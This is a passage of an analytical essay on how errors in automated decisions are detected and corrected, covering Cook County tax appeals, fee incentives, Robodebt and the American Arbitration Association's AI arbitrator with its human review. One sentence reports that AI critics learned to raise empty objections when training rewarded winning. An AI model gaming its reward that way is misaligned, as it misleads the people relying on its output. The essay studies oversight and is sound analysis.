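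A hired lawyer still lacks a real loser's memory of the events. Real parties could take part if nothing depended on the result. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), which govern its AI arbitrator, let the two sides choose at the start to receive a non-binding advisory award. Parties who chose this could also agree to join a study that planted errors in some awards, and receive a clean award at the end.

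### Who appeals a property-tax value

Simulations can show how well people find errors when paid to look, but not whether people harmed by errors will look on their own. Property tax offers good evidence on that. Local governments in the United States tax a home in proportion to the value an official assessor gives it, and an owner who thinks the value is too high can appeal.

*Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) studies home valuations in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. Until 2018 the county used simple statistical models and undocumented manual adjustments, which overvalued cheaper homes relative to their prices. Liu's estimates for Chicago in 2020 imply that the assessor's valuation, as a share of the home's price, was about 50% higher for a $200,000 home than for a $543,000 home. In 2021 the assessor switched Chicago to a machine-learning model with richer data, which removed about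 half of this distortion. The change lowered the $200,000 home's valuation by about $39,000 relative to the more expensive one, a difference of roughly $660 a year in tax.

Appeals don't seem to have corrected the overvaluation of cheap homes before the new model arrived. Liu's estimate of the model's effect is nearly the same whether it uses the original values or those that stood after appeals. If owners of cheap homes had been winning many reductions, the model would have had less left to correct. Liu also cites Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2025), who find that lower-income and Hispanic owners use appeals least.

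Part of the reason may be that a successful appeal saves more money on an expensive home, while the work may be much the same. At Chicago's tax rate of about 1.69%, a value that is 10% too high costs the owner of a $200,000 home about $340 a year and the owner of a $1 million home about $1,690. An adviser who kept a third of the first year's saving would earn $113 on the cheaper home and $563 on the more expensive one.

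But money can't be the whole explanation. If the assessor valued the $543,000 home correctly in 2020, the $200,000 home was overvalued by about $107,000, and its owner was overpaying by about $1,800 a year. Many such owners may not have known, because they couldn't tell from their own papers how their assessment compared with their neighbours'. Assessed values in Liu's data were typically about 14% below sale prices, so an owner could be paying too much compared with the neighbours even if the value on the notice looked low.

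Cook County already publishes enough data for a linked audit of its assessments. The records cover sale prices, assessed values before and after appeal, and whether the owner had professional help. An analyst could take every home that sold, mark those assessed at least 20% too high compared with other sales in the same township, and count how many won a reduction. Breaking the results down by price would show whether errors are corrected more often for expensive homes or cheaper ones. Sale prices are an imperfect measure, since some buyers overpay and the homes that sell are not a random sample.

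Liu also found that errors can appear or disappear while assessed values stay fixed. In the county's southern suburbs, prices in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022, while those in the most expensive fifth rose by about a quarter. With the 2017 values still in force, the gap between cheap and expensive homes narrowed by nearly a fifth. Liu therefore recommends timing audits by market movements rather than the calendar. A detection rate also goes out of date when the facts behind the decisions change, even if the software and the appeal process stay the same.

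### Paying for challenges

Fee awards, which make the agency pay a successful challenger's lawyer, would help with small claims. Suppose a challenge takes $1,000 of a lawyer's time, and reviewers reverse 80% of wrong denials and 10% of right ones. A lawyer who gets $F$ for a win and nothing for a loss will take good cases and refuse bad ones if

$$0.8F > 1{,}000 > 0.1F,$$

which any award between $1,250 and $10,000 satisfies. Shavell's filing fee had to differ between large and small claims, but this award works equally well for a claim worth $100 or $10,000. It depends on lawyers being able to tell good cases from bad before they start. It should also be due when the agency gives in before a ruling, or the agency could avoid paying by conceding late. And claimants still have to suspect an error and find a lawyer.

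Paid challengers would work on decisions that nobody has contested. The agency has to pay them for finding errors without encouraging empty objections, which AI critics learned to produce when training rewarded them for winning. It could pay a sum $b$ for each objection that a reviewer accepts and deduct $d$ for each one that the reviewer rejects. A challenger who gives an objection a chance $q$ of success then gains by raising it only if

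$$q > \frac{d}{b+d}.$$

If challengers receive $400 for each successful objection and lose $100 for each failed one, they gain on average by raising any objection with more than a one-in-five chance of success. If the deduction is also $400, they gain only from objections that are more likely than not to succeed. An agency should set a low deduction if missed errors do great harm and a high one if its reviewers are overloaded. Challengers also need permission to phone the person affected by the decision, since the file may not contain the fact that matters.

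When the error is in a rule, an audit needs a public advocate, an official who can bring challenges in their own name. In the Robodebt scheme, an advocate could have used the few hundred rulings that recipients had won to contest every other debt the department had raised. The advocate would have needed access to every ruling, and the right to insist on a published decision when the department offered to drop a single debt. Innocence organisations and prosecutors' review units do similar work for prisoners.

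Group claims spread the cost of one challenge over many losers. If a court case costs A$500,000 and has an 80% chance of success, 285 people with debts of A$2,200 each would just break even on average, while any one of them would lose money by suing alone. People must notice the error to join a claim that requires them to sign up, but a claim that covers everyone who doesn't opt out includes those who haven't noticed it. A settlement may still end an opt-out claim before a court rules.

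### Checking an AI arbitrator's summary before anyone has lost

Parties can also correct errors before there is a decision to challenge. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes in which both sides agree to use it and to rely only on documents. The AAA trained it on about 1,500 earlier awards, according to *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Er, Smiley and colleagues, 2025), a collection of lawyers' comments. The claimant pays $2,500.

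The American Arbitration Association's rules and the FAQ on its *AI Arbitrator* web page show what each side can correct and when.

| Stage | What happens | What the parties can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | Each side files its arguments and documents, with 10 business days for each filing | Their own filings |
| Summaries | The software summarises the claims, exhibits and legal authorities, then the whole case with a timeline | Both sides can comment |
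| Analysis | The software analyses the key issues, and the human arbitrator gives it feedback | Nothing, because they don't see it |
| Draft award | The software drafts, and the arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites | Nothing, because they don't see it |
| Final award | The arbitrator signs, normally within 5 business days of the end of the comment stage | Clerical, typographical and calculation errors, for 10 business days |

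So the parties can correct the software's account of what they said, before anyone knows who will lose, but they can't correct its reasoning. The web page is confusing on this point because it refers to a "case narrative and analysis for parties to validate or edit", but later says the parties don't see the analysis of the key issues.

The American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* calls the parties the "first level of human oversight". As Mayer Brown (2025) notes, parties often feel that an arbitrator has not understood their evidence or arguments. If the software misrepresented an expert's report, the party relying on that report could object before the award, after which it would usually be too late. Both sides also check in every case, so their corrections are not distorted by who lost and who could afford to complain.

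Checking before the award is less focused, though. Suppose a summary contains 60 statements and the award turns out to depend on three of them. A loser would check those three, but before the award both sides have to check all 60 with equal care, and a busy lawyer may skim. A party can better guess which statements will matter with the AAA's Resolution Simulator, which uses the same software to model an outcome from one side's submission. Smiley and Rogers, two of the lawyers in the collection, expect parties to build imitations of the software for the same purpose, which would favour those with the best tools.

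The comment stage also comes too early to catch errors that first appear in the draft, such as the invented cases in the Quebec award. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* makes the human arbitrator responsible for catching such errors. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, warns that people who review a machine's recommendation tend to accept it even when it contains errors.

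The arbitrator could instead give both sides a few days to review the draft's findings of fact and list of authorities, without the conclusion. This would put any fake case or misquoted contract in front of the people best placed to notice it, but the findings would often reveal who was winning. Three lawyers at Winston & Strawn, also writing in the collection, accept that the draft may stay secret in simple cases but think complex ones may call for disclosure.

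The AAA could already measure how well the comment stage works, because its platform holds the filings, the summaries and presumably the comments. Auditors would check the original summaries in 100 cases against the documents. If they found 120 errors and the parties had pointed out 90 of them, the parties' detection rate would be 75%, give or take eight points. The rules keep all case materials confidential, so outsiders couldn't do this without the AAA's help.

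According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the AAA's AI arbitrator had not produced an award by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. Simson (2026), in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, found many lawyers reluctant to be the first to use it. There has been little to measure so far because losing parties had no awards to challenge.

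The AAA's claims about speed therefore need some caution. It advertises decisions that come 20–25% faster, a figure it published before the launch and attributed to testing. According to Bloomberg Government, it has also said that cases would take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, a far larger saving. If both sides used all the time the rules allow, the response and the three rounds of submissions alone would take 40 business days, or eight weeks.

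### Would a court enforce the award?

A losing party will probably argue that a machine decided the case. Letters Blogatory's *The Robot Arbitrator Can’t Issue Confirmable Awards* argues that courts couldn't confirm an award made by AI alone. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 lets courts confirm awards made by arbitrators, whom dictionaries of the period define as people. The Act also lets courts cancel awards for human failings such as corruption and misbehaviour. The parties can't agree to change the Act, so only Congress could make purely AI awards enforceable. Amy Schmitz, a law professor quoted by Bloomberg Government, also doubts that such awards would be enforceable, though she points out that the Act requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms.

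The AAA's version is legally safer because a person signs the award, and the blog post concludes that it is probably consistent with the Act. A reader replied that providers might have a person sign an AI draft as a formality. A signature may also not be enough abroad. Richman and Sabbath, writing in the collection, note that France and the United Arab Emirates require a human arbitrator, and think an award might be set aside there.

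How much the arbitrator must do before signing is unsettled. Adams and Reese's *AI in Arbitration* treats deciding first and then drafting with AI as safer than asking AI for a ruling and adding little analysis. The AAA's system starts with the software's draft, which looks closer to the riskier approach. But under its rules both parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, so a losing party could hardly claim to be surprised that AI was used. The better complaint would be that the promised human review never took place.

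That complaint would be very hard to prove. The parties agree not to call the arbitrator or AAA staff as witnesses, and they never see the draft. The losing party may ask the AAA for case documents, but the AAA decides which ones are confidential.

The AAA could publish how often its arbitrators change the software's drafts, and by how much. Few changes could mean that the drafts are good or that the arbitrators are inattentive, and planting errors in simulated drafts would distinguish the two. The AAA's web page lists nine arbitrators. If each reviewed ten simulated drafts with two planted errors in each, the AAA would have 180 chances to see whether they catch mistakes, without risking any real party's case.
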